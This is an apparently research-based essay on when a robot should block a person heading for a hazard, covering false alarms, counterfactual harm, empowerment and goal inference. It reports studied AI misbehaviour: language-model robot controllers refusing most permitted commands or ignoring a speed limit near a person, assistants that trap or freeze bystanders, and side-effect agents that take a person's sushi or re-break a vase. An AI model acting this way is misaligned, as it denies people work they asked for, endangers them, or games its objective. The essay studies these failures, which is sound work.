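Two thirds of the alarms are false with an early trigger. The late trigger avoids false alarms but leaves no free cell for the robot to block, so everyone who heads for the lava falls in. Reducing the threshold from four cells to two gives the robot less time without preventing any false alarms. The facing test doesn't prevent them either, because all three people face the lava until they reach the fork.

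The share of false alarms also depends on how many people are heading for the lava. If it is one person in a hundred instead of one in three, the early trigger produces 99 false alarms for every real one. Let p be the share of people heading for the lava, F the cost of a fall and B the cost of blocking someone who was safe. If an early alarm always leads to a rescue and a late one never does, the average cost per person is (1 − p) × B for the early trigger and p × F for the late one. The early trigger is better when

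F / B > (1 − p) / p.

If one person in three is heading for the lava, blocking is justified only if a fall is more than twice as bad as blocking someone who was safe. The fall must be more than 99 times as bad if only one person in a hundred is heading there. Most people would probably accept both ratios for a fall into lava, but not for a slip on a wet floor.

*Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) uses "worst-case distinctiveness", the largest number of steps someone can take before revealing their goal. On this board it is three. A designer may be able to reduce it by changing the board. If the walls made people with safe destinations turn off at (2, 4), the number would fall to one. A threshold of three cells would then catch only the person heading for the lava, with two free cells to spare.

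The robot can also respond to an early alarm without blocking everyone, by waiting at (5, 4) if it can get there before the person does. Only someone heading for the lava has to pass through that cell, so people with safe destinations turn off at the fork and never meet the robot. A false alarm then delays only the robot. This works only if the safe routes branch off before the last cell that the robot can block. In the earlier example with the pit, the person's destination was the cell right beside the pit, so the robot could not guard that cell without occupying the destination.

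### Lost autonomy and the order to stop

Alvarez and colleagues blame the needless blocking on both their threshold and the First Law, which does not count lost autonomy as harm. A robot could keep its owners safe by refusing to let them leave the house, or by frightening them into staying indoors, without breaking any of the laws, though the researchers add that nobody would buy such a robot.

Under the First Law, B is zero in the formula above. A needless block then carries no penalty, so the early trigger is better no matter how few people are heading for the lava. A robot that followed the law consistently would use the largest threshold it could.

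They also object that nobody can predict a free person's actions with certainty. Someone may set out on a safe path and change their mind too late for the robot to react, so a robot's plan can only save the person with some probability. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their overall consequences, might accept that, but the First Law allows no exceptions. Alvarez and colleagues conclude that the law is both unrealistic and incomplete. Each fault makes the other worse, because a robot that must be certain has to stop everyone who might conceivably walk into the lava, and the law gives it no reason not to.

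The Second Law tells a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. Alvarez and colleagues did not program the Second Law, but they argue that it would make no difference. If the person ordered the robot to stop the rescue, the robot would predict that obeying would let the person come to harm, and it would ignore the order.

This follows from the ranking of the laws only if the person's order doesn't change the robot's estimate of the danger, but an order can change it. A bare "stop" is weak evidence that the person is safe, because someone who hasn't noticed the lava would also object to a robot in their way. "I know about the lava, and I'm going to stand next to it" is much stronger evidence. A robot that used that statement to revise its prediction could let the person pass without changing the ranking of the laws.

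*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) goes further and argues that if a machine refuses an order to protect the person who gave it, that person should be able to overrule it. This does not extend to risks to others, because bystanders have not consented to them. On the grid, a person could then tell the robot to stop protecting them, but not to stop protecting anyone else.

For adults who know about the hazard, this seems a better rule than ignoring the order. It would be a poor rule for Alvarez and colleagues' simulated person, whose route search doesn't account for lava. The robot would first have to tell the person what lies ahead, and a spoken warning inconveniences a safe person far less than a blocked path.

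### Observing before acting

One of two remedies Alvarez and colleagues suggest is to let the robot watch a person for a while, as long as that is safe, before it decides whether to interfere. People with safe destinations could then pass close to lava without the robot following them.

Watching does not help on the 7×7 board, because the three people behave identically until the fork. The robot learns where a person is going only when they leave (4, 4), and by then it can no longer block the way to the lava. Watching helps only if people's routes begin to differ while a rescue is still possible.

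*Models of Intervention* (Weerawardhana, Whitley and Roberts, 2022) gives an example in which watching fails even though the observer knows where the pit is. A person walks from cell W1 to cell Z3 (the letters are columns) and can't see a pit at Y3. The observer uses a standard method for recognising plans. For each place the person might end up, it compares the shortest plan that includes the observed moves with the shortest plan that does not. If both plans are the same length, the observed moves provide no evidence.

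The person moves to X1, then Y1, then Y2. After each move the difference is zero for both the pit and Z3, so the observer reaches no decision. The next move takes the person into the pit.

A robot has to predict a person's route as well as their destination. Here, the person wanted to reach Z3 all along, and only some of the equally short routes there pass through the pit. Likewise, on the 15×15 board, a person whose destination is safe may still walk through lava to reach it.

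Weerawardhana and colleagues had more success with an observer that generates many ways the person could continue and sorts them into safe and unsafe ones, instead of trying to infer where the person is going. A trained classifier then uses features of these continuations to decide whether to step in. On their benchmark problems, the classifiers did better than three plan-recognition methods. But their observer is given the person's goal in advance, unlike the robot of Alvarez and colleagues.

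Observation may be more useful when it covers many people over a long time. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj et al., 2026) applies this idea to factory robots that stop when someone enters a protective zone around them. A large zone lets the robot move fast, because it has room to brake, but people just walking past keep setting it off. A small zone causes fewer stops but may force the robot to work more slowly. The best size depends on how many people walk past, which nobody knows when the robot is installed.

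The researchers recorded people's movements around the robot with a camera over several shifts and separated those who were working with it from those passing by. They then replayed the recorded paths against each permitted zone, counted the stops it would have caused, and recommended the zone that lost the least total time to stops and slow movement. In one workplace this reduced the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two workplaces they tested.

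A designer could set the danger threshold on a grid in a similar way, using recorded walks to see how many people head for the lava and where the routes separate. This method would probably estimate false alarms much better than missed rescues, because most recordings would show many people walking past a hazard and few or none falling into it. Bajrami and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating their minimum safety distance from a braking formula instead of the recordings.

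### Counting lost autonomy as harm

The other remedy Alvarez and colleagues suggest is to widen the meaning of "harm" to include psychological harm and the loss of autonomy, and perhaps of privacy and fairness. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) already lists "autonomy/agency loss" as a harm and defines it as losing the ability to make informed decisions or pursue goals. A robot that keeps a person from their destination harms them under this definition.

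Alvarez and colleagues acknowledge that people differ in whether they experience the same action as help or as a violation of their autonomy. The law would have to be adjusted for each user, and it would lose the simplicity that made it attractive.

The right adjustment can also depend on the situation. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) asked several groups, including residents and relatives, how a care robot should behave. All the groups agreed that the robot should accept a resident's refusal to go to a therapy session, although most wanted it to try to motivate the resident first. But when a resident's safety was at stake, safety conflicted with autonomy, and one participant put safety first.

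If blocking a safe person also counts as harm and the law forbids all harm, a robot that cannot guard (5, 4) on the 7×7 board has no permitted action when the person reaches the fork, because blocking may harm a person who was safe and letting them pass may allow them to fall. This wider definition of harm is useful only if the robot can weigh one harm against another, which means giving up the absolute law.

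Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, provide a way of weighing them. They measure the harm of an action by how much worse off it leaves a person, by that person's own values, than some default action would have done:

harm = expected value of max(0, U(default) − U(action)),

where U is the person's utility, a number for how good the outcome is for them. The comparison is made separately for each possible case, so a benefit to one person does not cancel out a harm to another.

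They illustrate this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. The first cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% of patients survive, but the first harms nobody, while half of those killed by the second, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it. A decision-maker can account for this harm by choosing the action with the highest value of U − λ × harm, where λ (lambda) is the weight given to avoiding harm.

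On the 7×7 board, suppose that walking on safely is worth 0 to a person, being stopped is worth −1 and falling into the lava is worth −10. Harm is measured against a default in which the robot carries on with its own task. If the robot blocks everyone at the fork, the average utility is −1 and the average harm is 2/3, because two people in three lose 1 point. If it carries on, the average utility is −10/3, or about −3.33, and the harm is zero. When the weight on harm is λ = 3, the robot blocks everyone, because −1 − 3 × 2/3 = −3 is better than −3.33. With λ = 4, the score for blocking falls to about −3.67, so the robot lets everyone pass.

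The definition therefore makes the robot count what it does to safe people, but it also has a consequence that Asimov would not have wanted. Under this default, letting someone fall counts as a failure to help, not as harm, so the more strongly the robot avoids causing harm, the less willing it is to rescue anyone. If the designer makes blocking the default instead, carrying on has an average harm of 3, because one person in three loses 9 points, and the robot blocks whenever λ is zero or more. Richens and colleagues mention the same ambiguity in Asimov's wording, where allowing harm could mean either causing it by inaction or failing to provide a benefit.

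Their method is still the more promising of the two remedies, because it is useful even when the robot cannot learn the person's destination in time. But it requires a number for how bad it is for a person to be stopped, and the −1 used here is arbitrary. Empowerment, which measures how many different future states a person can bring about, could provide a less arbitrary one.

### Stopping the robot instead of the person

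Many working robots follow the simpler rule of stopping when a person comes close. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's tasks from video and passes the movements to other software. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work only once the area is clear. The model also did better than its predecessor, ER 1.6, on a benchmark for detecting people nearby. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) states that stopping safely when someone comes too close is a key requirement of the safety standards for robots that work alongside people.

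This rule enforces an avoidance constraint. The hazard is the robot itself, so the robot doesn't need to know where the person is going. If the person was only walking past, they keep walking, and the false alarm delays the robot's work by a few seconds. In the simulation by Alvarez and colleagues, a false alarm sent the robot on a detour and also kept the person from their destination.

But the halting rule doesn't protect people from anything other than the robot. On a board with lava, a robot that followed only this rule would stop when a person came near and stay still while they walked into the lava. The rule avoids the autonomy problem by leaving out the second half of the First Law, which forbids a robot from allowing harm through inaction.

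Safety stops can slow a task considerably. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, estimated the delay for a soldering robot on a production line for electric motors. They recorded the robot and the people around it while it made ten motors, then replayed the recording with different safety rules. A rule that stopped the robot whenever anything came within 0.2 metres of its table added 23% to the normal production time of 159 seconds per motor, or about 37 seconds. Their own system, which slows the robot when something enters an outer zone and stops it only when something enters an inner one, added 9%, or about 14 seconds. A stop zone that varied with the speed of the robot's arm added 11%. All the authors work for the company that makes the robot, and they did not seek safety certification for the system.

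The rule sometimes holds up the person as well as the robot. If the robot halts in a corridor one cell wide, on the only route to the person's destination, each waits for the other to move away. Unless the person turns back, neither can proceed. To avoid this, the designer would have to let the robot back away slowly or choose its stopping places in advance.

Stopping is also harder for a robot with legs, which may fall over if it loses power. The system in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore sends the humanoid a stop command through a safety controller instead of cutting its power.

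Language models that control robots can also apply such rules too strictly or too loosely. Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, gave several older, small models written rules for operating a humanoid. The robot could move at no more than 30% of its top speed when a person was closer than 1 metre, and had to stop when a person was closer than 0.5 metres. For 17 of the 100 commands in each session, the correct response was to slow down to the limit. With the full conversation in its context, Gemini 2.5 Flash did this for an average of 1.8 of the 17 and refused to move for the others. GPT-4o-mini sometimes moved at the full requested speed with a person 0.6 metres away. It also kept refusing commands for up to eight turns after a disconnected camera was working again. In a simulation, qwen3:30b avoided breaking any rules by refusing 62% of its commands.

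The models were also slow. The three that ran in the cloud typically took 3.7 to 5.9 seconds to respond to a command. At 1.6 metres per second, the walking speed that safety engineers assume, a person covers about 6 metres in 3.7 seconds, so a model that slow cannot enforce a stopping distance of half a metre. The researchers recommend leaving fixed limits like this to a simple monitor that does not depend on a language model.

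They did not test Gemini Robotics ER 2, a newer model that Google built for faster responses. Google does not present it as a safety device either. Its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on it for work in which a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, written about earlier models, describes stopping for people as ongoing research and not as a guaranteed safety-rated system.

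## Measuring how much freedom of movement a person loses

The penalty for blocking a person has so far been either zero, as for Alvarez and colleagues' robot, or an arbitrary 1 point. A robot could use empowerment to calculate the penalty from the map instead of relying on such guesses.

### Empowerment and the count of reachable cells

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings. Suppose a person in state s is about to make T moves. Let A be the sequence of moves and S_T the state it leads to. The definition, as Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, give it, is

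E(s) = max over p(A) of I(A; S_T | s), where I(A; S_T | s) = H(S_T | s) − H(S_T | A, s).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first H is an observer's uncertainty about where the person will end up. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the person's moves. The difference, called mutual information, measures how much the person's moves determine where they end up. The maximum runs over every way of choosing moves, so empowerment measures what the person could do, regardless of what they actually do.

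On a grid where moves always work, the moves settle the final cell and the second H is zero. The first H is largest when every reachable cell is equally likely, which leaves

E(s) = log₂(number of cells the person can be in after T moves).

An agent that can reach eight cells has 3 bits of empowerment, and each additional bit doubles the number of reachable cells. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) illustrate this in *Empowerment* with a 10×10 maze in which the agent moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put each turn. Over five turns, its empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) in the most confined positions to 5.52 bits (46 reachable cells) in the most open. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that states with high empowerment are central in a precise mathematical sense, even when actions have random results.

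### A robot in the next cell

A person can step in four directions or stand still. Suppose the robot moves into the cell to the person's right and stays there. The table gives the number of cells the person can reach before and after the robot arrives.

| Where the person is | Cells within 2 moves | Loss in bits | Cells within 5 moves | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 13, then 11 | 0.24 | 61, then 58 | 0.07 |
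| Bottom left corner of a room | 6, then 4 | 0.58 | 21, then 18 | 0.22 |
| Corridor one cell wide | 5, then 3 | 0.74 | 11, then 6 | 0.87 |
| Left-hand dead end of a corridor | 3, then 1 | 1.58 | 6, then 1 | 2.58 |

In all four blocks, the robot takes away two of the cells the person could reach within two moves, its own and the one behind it. A planner that counted lost cells would treat the blocks as equally bad. The loss in bits is more than six times as large in the dead end as on open floor, because the logarithm depends on the share of options lost.

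The loss also depends on the number of moves considered. Given five moves, a person on open floor can walk round the robot, and the loss almost disappears. In the corridor, the person can't get round the robot, so the loss grows with the number of moves, approaching 1 bit, which means losing half of the person's options. A robot that has to wait should therefore wait on open floor.

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed that robots maximise people's empowerment instead of following Asimov's laws. In their simulations, positions right beside the person scored badly because the robot was in the way, and beyond a certain distance the robot's position made no difference. When a laser barrier blocked the person but was harmless to the robot, the robot's best position was in the beam, where it blocked the laser and let the person past.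 This was the best position only when the person was close enough to use the gap.

### Helping someone without knowing where they are going

Du and colleagues tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. An assistant could move the blocks to adjacent free cells. It saw the blocks and the person but not the person's goal. To score a position, it sampled 1,000 possible continuations, counted the different arrangements of blocks and person that resulted, and took the logarithm of that count.

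They compared this with goal inference, in which the assistant keeps a probability for each candidate goal and updates it after every move the person makes. They ran each method for 100 trials with random goals. When four blocks enclosed the person in the centre of the grid, the empowerment assistant freed them every time, and they reached the goal in an average of 4.8 steps. When goal inference had two candidates and one was correct, the person also always reached the goal, in an average of only 2.57 steps. Goal inference succeeded in 50% of trials when it treated every cell as a candidate, and in 55% when it had two candidates that were both wrong. The gap between the methods was smaller when the person was trapped in a corner, where goal inference succeeded in at least 90% of trials.

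Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so neither of them moved again. Du and colleagues point out that if the assistant had switched to empowerment at that moment, it would have moved the block away. In their results, goal inference did better when the list of goals was short and correct, and empowerment did better otherwise. But the grid had no hazard, so giving the person more options could not hurt them.

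The same measure can restrain a robot that has its own destination. Van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020), in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot to cross a space with five simulated people. Its reward gave three quarters of the weight to the people's empowerment and one quarter to reaching its goal safely. The people took 9.1 seconds on average to reach their own goals, the same as when the robot was invisible to them and they made no effort to avoid it. They took 10.7 seconds with a strong rival method, whose robot had learned that people would get out of its way. The robot trained on empowerment took 10.9 seconds to reach its own goal, 0.3 seconds longer than the rival, while the people reached theirs 1.6 seconds sooner on average. The simulated people followed a standard collision-avoidance program, so they were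 more predictable than a real crowd.

### The person the assistant is not helping

An assistant that increases one person's options can reduce another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of test problems called Disempower-Grid to measure this. Each 5×5 board has walls, movable boxes and three agents: a user, a bystander and an assistant that works only for the user. The user and the bystander use A* to plan paths to their goals, and each earns a point on arrival and gets a new goal in a random open cell. Neither can walk through a box.

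Yang and colleagues measure effective empowerment, which is the mutual information in the formula above without the maximum. It describes the influence a person's moves have under a given pattern of behaviour, here over three steps. In practice, they estimate how strongly the person's first move affects their position three steps later if everyone moves at random after that. They add up the bystander's empowerment over an episode, discounting later steps, and call the total J. The bystander's loss is

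D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant),

where the reference assistant acts at random. If D is above zero, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

Assistants were trained by reinforcement learning either to maximise the user's empowerment or to perform goal inference, which meant working out the user's goal and helping the user reach it. Neither objective took account of the bystander. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment, with 100 random layouts for each row.

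| What the assistant can do | Maximising user's empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without occupying a cell | 31% | 58% |
| The same, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the objectives could be due to chance in the first two rows, but not in the last two. A more capable assistant was therefore not always worse for the bystander, and the assistant's objective mattered most when it could do the most. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inference assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The other assistant already assumed random bystander movement when it calculated the user's options, so it had less to gain from freezing the bystander.

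They also looked at the layouts where the bystander lost most. One assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and stood on that goal for the rest of the episode. Another, which could also pull, arranged the boxes to leave a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way. Like the robot that stopped on the cell beside the pit, these assistants blocked someone whose goal they didn't know, but they weren't trying to protect anyone.

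In another layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because the user never needed that corner. This counts as disempowerment only because the reference is an assistant that moves boxes at random, which sometimes frees the bystander by accident. If the reference were an assistant that did nothing, leaving the box in place would not count as disempowerment.

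The percentages also depend on how the program generates layouts. It starts the user in a cell with few free neighbours and puts boxes around them, so on every board the user needs help and space is short. The rates show that the problem arises easily under those conditions, but they are not estimates of how often it would happen in a hospital or an office.

Yang and colleagues tested one remedy, an assistant that maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 other layouts, in which agents had to pick up a key before entering their goal. The assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander earned more points and the user earned fewer. The remedy also requires the assistant to know what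 each bystander can do, which becomes unrealistic as the number of bystanders grows.

A plain sum also allows a large gain for one person to outweigh another person's total loss. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a different total from a list of fairness axioms:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I),

where I is each person's power in bits, the sum runs over all the people, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula protects those with the least. Suppose a user and a bystander have 1 bit each and ξ is 1, so P is 0. The assistant could raise the user to 4 bits by trapping the bystander, who would be left with none. The plain sum rises from 2 to 4, which favours the move. P falls to about −0.09, which rules it out, and it would stay below zero however much the user gained. Heitzig and Potham have not yet tested the formula in experiments.

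### An agent that takes away someone's lunch

Interference can also come from a rule that has nothing to do with helping anyone. Designers want a robot not to break things on its way to a goal, and they can't list everything breakable. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore studied general penalties on change. At each step the agent receives

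reward − β × d(current state; comparison state),

where d measures how far the world has moved from some comparison state and β is the weight of the penalty. Their preferred measure, relative reachability, is the average drop in how easily the agent can reach every possible state:

d = average over all states x of max(0, R(comparison; x) − R(current; x)).

In its simplest form, R is 1 if the agent can get from one state to the other and 0 if it can't. Breaking a vase incurs a penalty because it makes every state with that vase intact unreachable. Breaking a hundred vases incurs a larger penalty.

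Their sushi grid shows how this can go wrong. A conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one cell to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person at the end eats the dish if it arrives. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal cell. Knocking the sushi off the belt on the way doesn't change how quickly the agent can get there, so only the penalty could give it a reason to touch the dish.

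The obvious comparison state is the one the agent started in, where the sushi was uneaten. Once the person eats it, the agent can never again reach a state that includes the dish. The penalty applies even though the agent did not cause this change, so the agent avoids it by taking the sushi off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues ran each version 20 times and scored it from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best. Relative reachability with this comparison state scored 0, worse than the 0.8 scored by an agent with no penalty.

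The second option is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent gets no penalty when they eat it and leaves the dish alone. This choice caused a different fault on a second grid, where the agent earned its reward by taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to match that outcome.

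The third option is to start from the previous step and work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its latest action.

| Comparison state | Sushi grid | Vase grid |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Takes the sushi from the person | Saves the vase |
| The world if the agent had never acted | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase, then puts it back to break |
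| The world if the agent had skipped its last action | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase |

These results are for relative reachability with a discount, which gives less weight to states that take longer to reach. The third option also requires the agent to simulate what happens after each action. A robot parked in an empty corridor obstructs nobody until someone arrives, so a comparison limited to the present would miss the effect.

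The third option is clearly the right choice in the sushi grid, but it has a drawback on a board with lava. If a person will fall into the lava unless the robot intervenes, the comparison state includes the fall, so the robot incurs no penalty for letting it happen. Only comparison with the starting state gives the robot a reason to prevent the fall, but it gives the robot an equal reason to stop the person from eating the sushi or doing anything else that cannot be undone. Richens and colleagues' measure of harm had the same difficulty with its choice of default.

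Krakovna and colleagues doubted that empowerment would solve the problem. They expected an agent that maximises its own empowerment to interfere too, and they noted that a penalty on lost empowerment would miss swaps. If the agent replaced the sushi with a vase, the number of options could stay the same. A person's empowerment has the same weakness, because a robot that closes the door to the room someone wants and opens a door to another room of the same size leaves the number of options unchanged. Relative reachability adds up only the losses, so the new room would not cancel out the loss of the old one. It might measure obstruction better than empowerment does if it used the cells a person can reach instead of the states the agent can reach.

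Ji and colleagues show more generally that, on a finite board, if nothing is known about what a person will want and no goal is favoured, high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to whatever the goal turns out to be. If some goals matter much more than others, a state with high empowerment may not help at all.

### Open options beside a hazard

The main objection to using empowerment for safety is that it counts a path into a hazard as an option. Suppose a person on open floor can reach 13 cells within two moves, and one of them is lava. A fence round the lava would reduce the count to 12 and the person's empowerment by 0.12 bits, so a robot that maximised the person's empowerment would take the fence down.

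Salge and Polani discuss an agent that prefers to have the option of jumping off a cliff but never jumps. This preference is harmless when the agent that counts the options also chooses among them. But when a robot looks after a person's options, the person makes the choice, and someone who hasn't noticed the lava may walk into it.

One reply is to look further ahead. Salge and Polani point out that death needs no separate penalty, because a dead person has no options and so has zero empowerment. A fall and a blocked path can then be measured on the same scale, and the earlier formula for choosing between an early and a late alarm no longer needs invented penalties. With the two-move figures, someone on open floor loses all 3.70 bits in a fall and 0.24 bits from a needless block, so the early alarm is better if more than about 6% of people are heading for the lava. In a corridor, where people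 have fewer options to lose and a block removes more of them, the threshold rises to 24%. The robot would therefore accept a 20% risk of someone walking into lava to keep the corridor clear, which few people would want.

The result is poor because the calculation covers a single turn, whereas a block soon ends and a fall may be permanent. If the planner adds up the bits lost over 100 turns and the block lasts for one, the corridor figure drops to about 0.3%. The number of turns counted therefore determines how many blocked paths the planner treats as equal to the loss of a life. Salge and Polani call the time horizon a critical limitation. They think the method suits dangers with immediate consequences, such as a fall into a pit, better than harm that builds up slowly.

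Heitzig and Potham respond by changing what counts as an option. Their measure adds up how likely a person is to attain each possible goal, given a model of how people actually behave, including their mistakes. They expect a robot with this objective to give someone the means to harm themselves only if it believes the person most probably won't do so. The robot would weigh the options gained now against those lost later. They present this as a hypothesis without a formal analysis, but they do analyse a robot that receives an order it cannot undo. In one example, where the person makes a mistake 10% of the time, the robot's best policy is to ask for confirmation once and then obey. Under this policy, someone on the grid who told the robot to stop guarding the lava would have to confirm the order before it obeyed.

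A designer can also keep the harm constraint separate and use empowerment only to choose among actions that satisfy it. Salge and Polani warn that a strict ranking would leave empowerment almost no influence, so the designer would need safety thresholds like those of Bremner and colleagues. On the 7×7 board, the robot would then wait at (5, 4) instead of blocking everyone at the fork, because waiting there keeps both safe destinations within the person's reach. This choice would not require knowing where the person was going or how many bits of empowerment a fall is worth.

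This seems the most practical use of the measure, but it doesn't help when every action that prevents the fall also blocks the person's destination. That happened beside the pit on the 5×5 board, where the right choice depends on how likely the person is to take the last step.

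## What happens when the person changes direction

To estimate how likely someone is to take the last step into a pit, a planner has to infer their current destination from their movements. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *I've Changed My Mind* that most research on this problem assumes the destination stays the same. But people sometimes turn back because they forgot something, or decide to go somewhere else, and the planner's earlier evidence then points to the wrong place.

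### From a straight line to a probability

The walking robot of Bremner and colleagues guessed that the stand-in was heading for the object closest to a line extended in its direction of travel. This rule works if people walk straight to where they are going and always go to an object the robot knows about, and the researchers assumed both. A stand-in that wasn't moving had no direction, so the robot inferred no destination and treated the stand-in as safe.

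The robot applied the rule about once a second and ignored earlier directions. If a person turned from a dangerous object to a safe one, the next evaluation would therefore be correct. But the rule treats every turn as a change of destination. Suppose a person on a grid starts at (1, 1), with lava at (6, 4) and a safe destination at (4, 6). A step right gives a line along row 1, which passes three cells from the lava and five from the safe destination, so the rule picks the lava. A step up then gives a line along column 2, four cells from the lava and two from the safe destination, so the rule picks the safe destination. After another step right, the rule picks the lava again. It would classify someone who zig-zags as in danger on every other move, and a robot that acted on this would turn back and forth.

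Goal inference, which Du and colleagues compared with empowerment, uses the whole walk. The usual way to update the probability of each destination is Bayes' formula:

P(destination | steps) ∝ P(steps | destination) × P(destination).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the planner rescales the results so that they add up to 1. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses this formula to model how people guess one another's goals from movements on a grid. For the first factor, the model calculates how good each step would be for someone heading to that destination, then assumes that people usually, but not always, take good steps.

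Baker and colleagues describe three versions of their model. In the first, the person's goal is fixed. The second adds a probability, γ (gamma), that the person changes goal after any step. If γ is close to 0, old and recent steps count almost equally. If it is 1, only the latest step counts, much as in the straight-line rule. In the third, people can have subgoals, such as dropping off a letter on the way. The difference between a subgoal and a change of goal matters to a robot guarding lava, because someone who has changed their mind may be out of danger, while someone on an errand will come back.

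### Six steps or two

A corridor is ten cells long, with destination A in cell 1 and destination B in cell 10. The person starts in cell 7, walks five steps left to cell 2, then turns round and walks right. At the start, both destinations are equally likely. Each step has a 90% chance of leading towards the person's true destination and a 10% chance of leading away from it, so a step towards A is nine times as likely if the person is heading for A as it is if they are heading for B, and the reverse holds for a step towards B.

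A planner that assumes a fixed goal multiplies the odds on A by nine for every step the person takes towards A. After five steps the odds are 59,049 to 1 (9⁵). Each step towards B divides them by nine, so it takes five steps to bring the odds back to even and a sixth to make B the likelier destination. The longer the person has walked towards A, the longer the planner takes to favour B after the person turns.

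A planner that allows a 5% chance of switching per step first adjusts its old probabilities for a possible switch and then takes account of the new step:

new P(A) ∝ P(step | A) × [0.95 × P(A) + 0.05 × P(B)].

After five steps towards A, this gives P(A) = 99.3%. Before the first contrary step, the bracket reduces that to 94.4%, leaving 5.6% for B. The step then multiplies A's share by 0.1 and B's by 0.9, giving 0.0944 and 0.0503. P(A) is therefore 0.0944 / (0.0944 + 0.0503), or 65%. For the second contrary step, the bracket is 63.7%, the products are 0.0637 and 0.3266, and P(A) drops to 16%.

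| Steps observed | P(A), fixed goal | P(A), 5% switching |
|---|---|---|
| Five towards A | 99.998% | 99.3% |
| Then one towards B | 99.98% | 65% |
| Two towards B | 99.9% | 16% |
| Three towards B | 98.8% | 3% |
| Four towards B | 90% | 1% |
| Five towards B | 50% | 1% |
| Six towards B | 10% | 1% |

A longer walk towards A would not make this planner slower to recognise the change, because its P(A) never rises above about 99.35%. Allowing for some chance of switching matters more than the exact value. With a 1% chance, the two destinations are almost equally likely after the second step towards B, and the probability of B reaches 90% after the third.

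The effect of a slow update depends on which end is dangerous. If the lava is at B, the robot reacts late to someone now heading for danger. The fixed-goal planner favours B only when the person reaches cell 8, with one free cell left before the lava, while the switching planner does so at cell 4, with five free cells left. These distances alone don't establish whether the robot can get there in time.

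If the lava is at A, the robot keeps protecting someone who has already turned away from it. Standing guard beside the lava only loses the robot some time, but trying to get in front of the person again may block their way to a safe destination. Since failing to protect someone in danger can be fatal and protecting someone unnecessarily is usually an inconvenience, a designer could reasonably require less evidence for the robot to start protecting a person than to stop.

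A planner that allows for switches is less certain of the person's goal when the person doesn't switch. After five steps towards A, it assigns B a probability nearly 400 times as high as the fixed-goal planner does. If B is the lava, this can lead the robot to block the person needlessly. By the earlier formula for false alarms, a robot with one last chance to act would block a person walking steadily to safety if it weighted a fall more than about 152 times as heavily as a needless block.

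The switching planner's predictions also become uncertain sooner. Four steps ahead, it gives only an 82% chance that the person will still be heading for A. A single stray step, perhaps around a puddle, lowers its P(A) to 65% but barely changes the fixed-goal planner's estimate. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a robot guarding a serious hazard, because it would otherwise be almost certain of the wrong destination for several steps when the person changes direction.

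### Replanning more often

Robots usually handle surprises by replanning at short intervals. This worked for the laboratory robots partly because the stand-ins were slow. The stand-in used by Bremner and colleagues walked at about 2 centimetres per second, half the rescuer's speed, so it moved about 2 centimetres in the second between plans. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second would move 1.6 metres in that time. To limit that movement to 2 centimetres, the robot would have to replan 80 times a second.

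Replanning accounts for the person's new position but doesn't by itself correct the planner's belief about where they are going. In the corridor, a fixed-goal planner could replan after every step and still favour the wrong destination for the first four steps after the turn.

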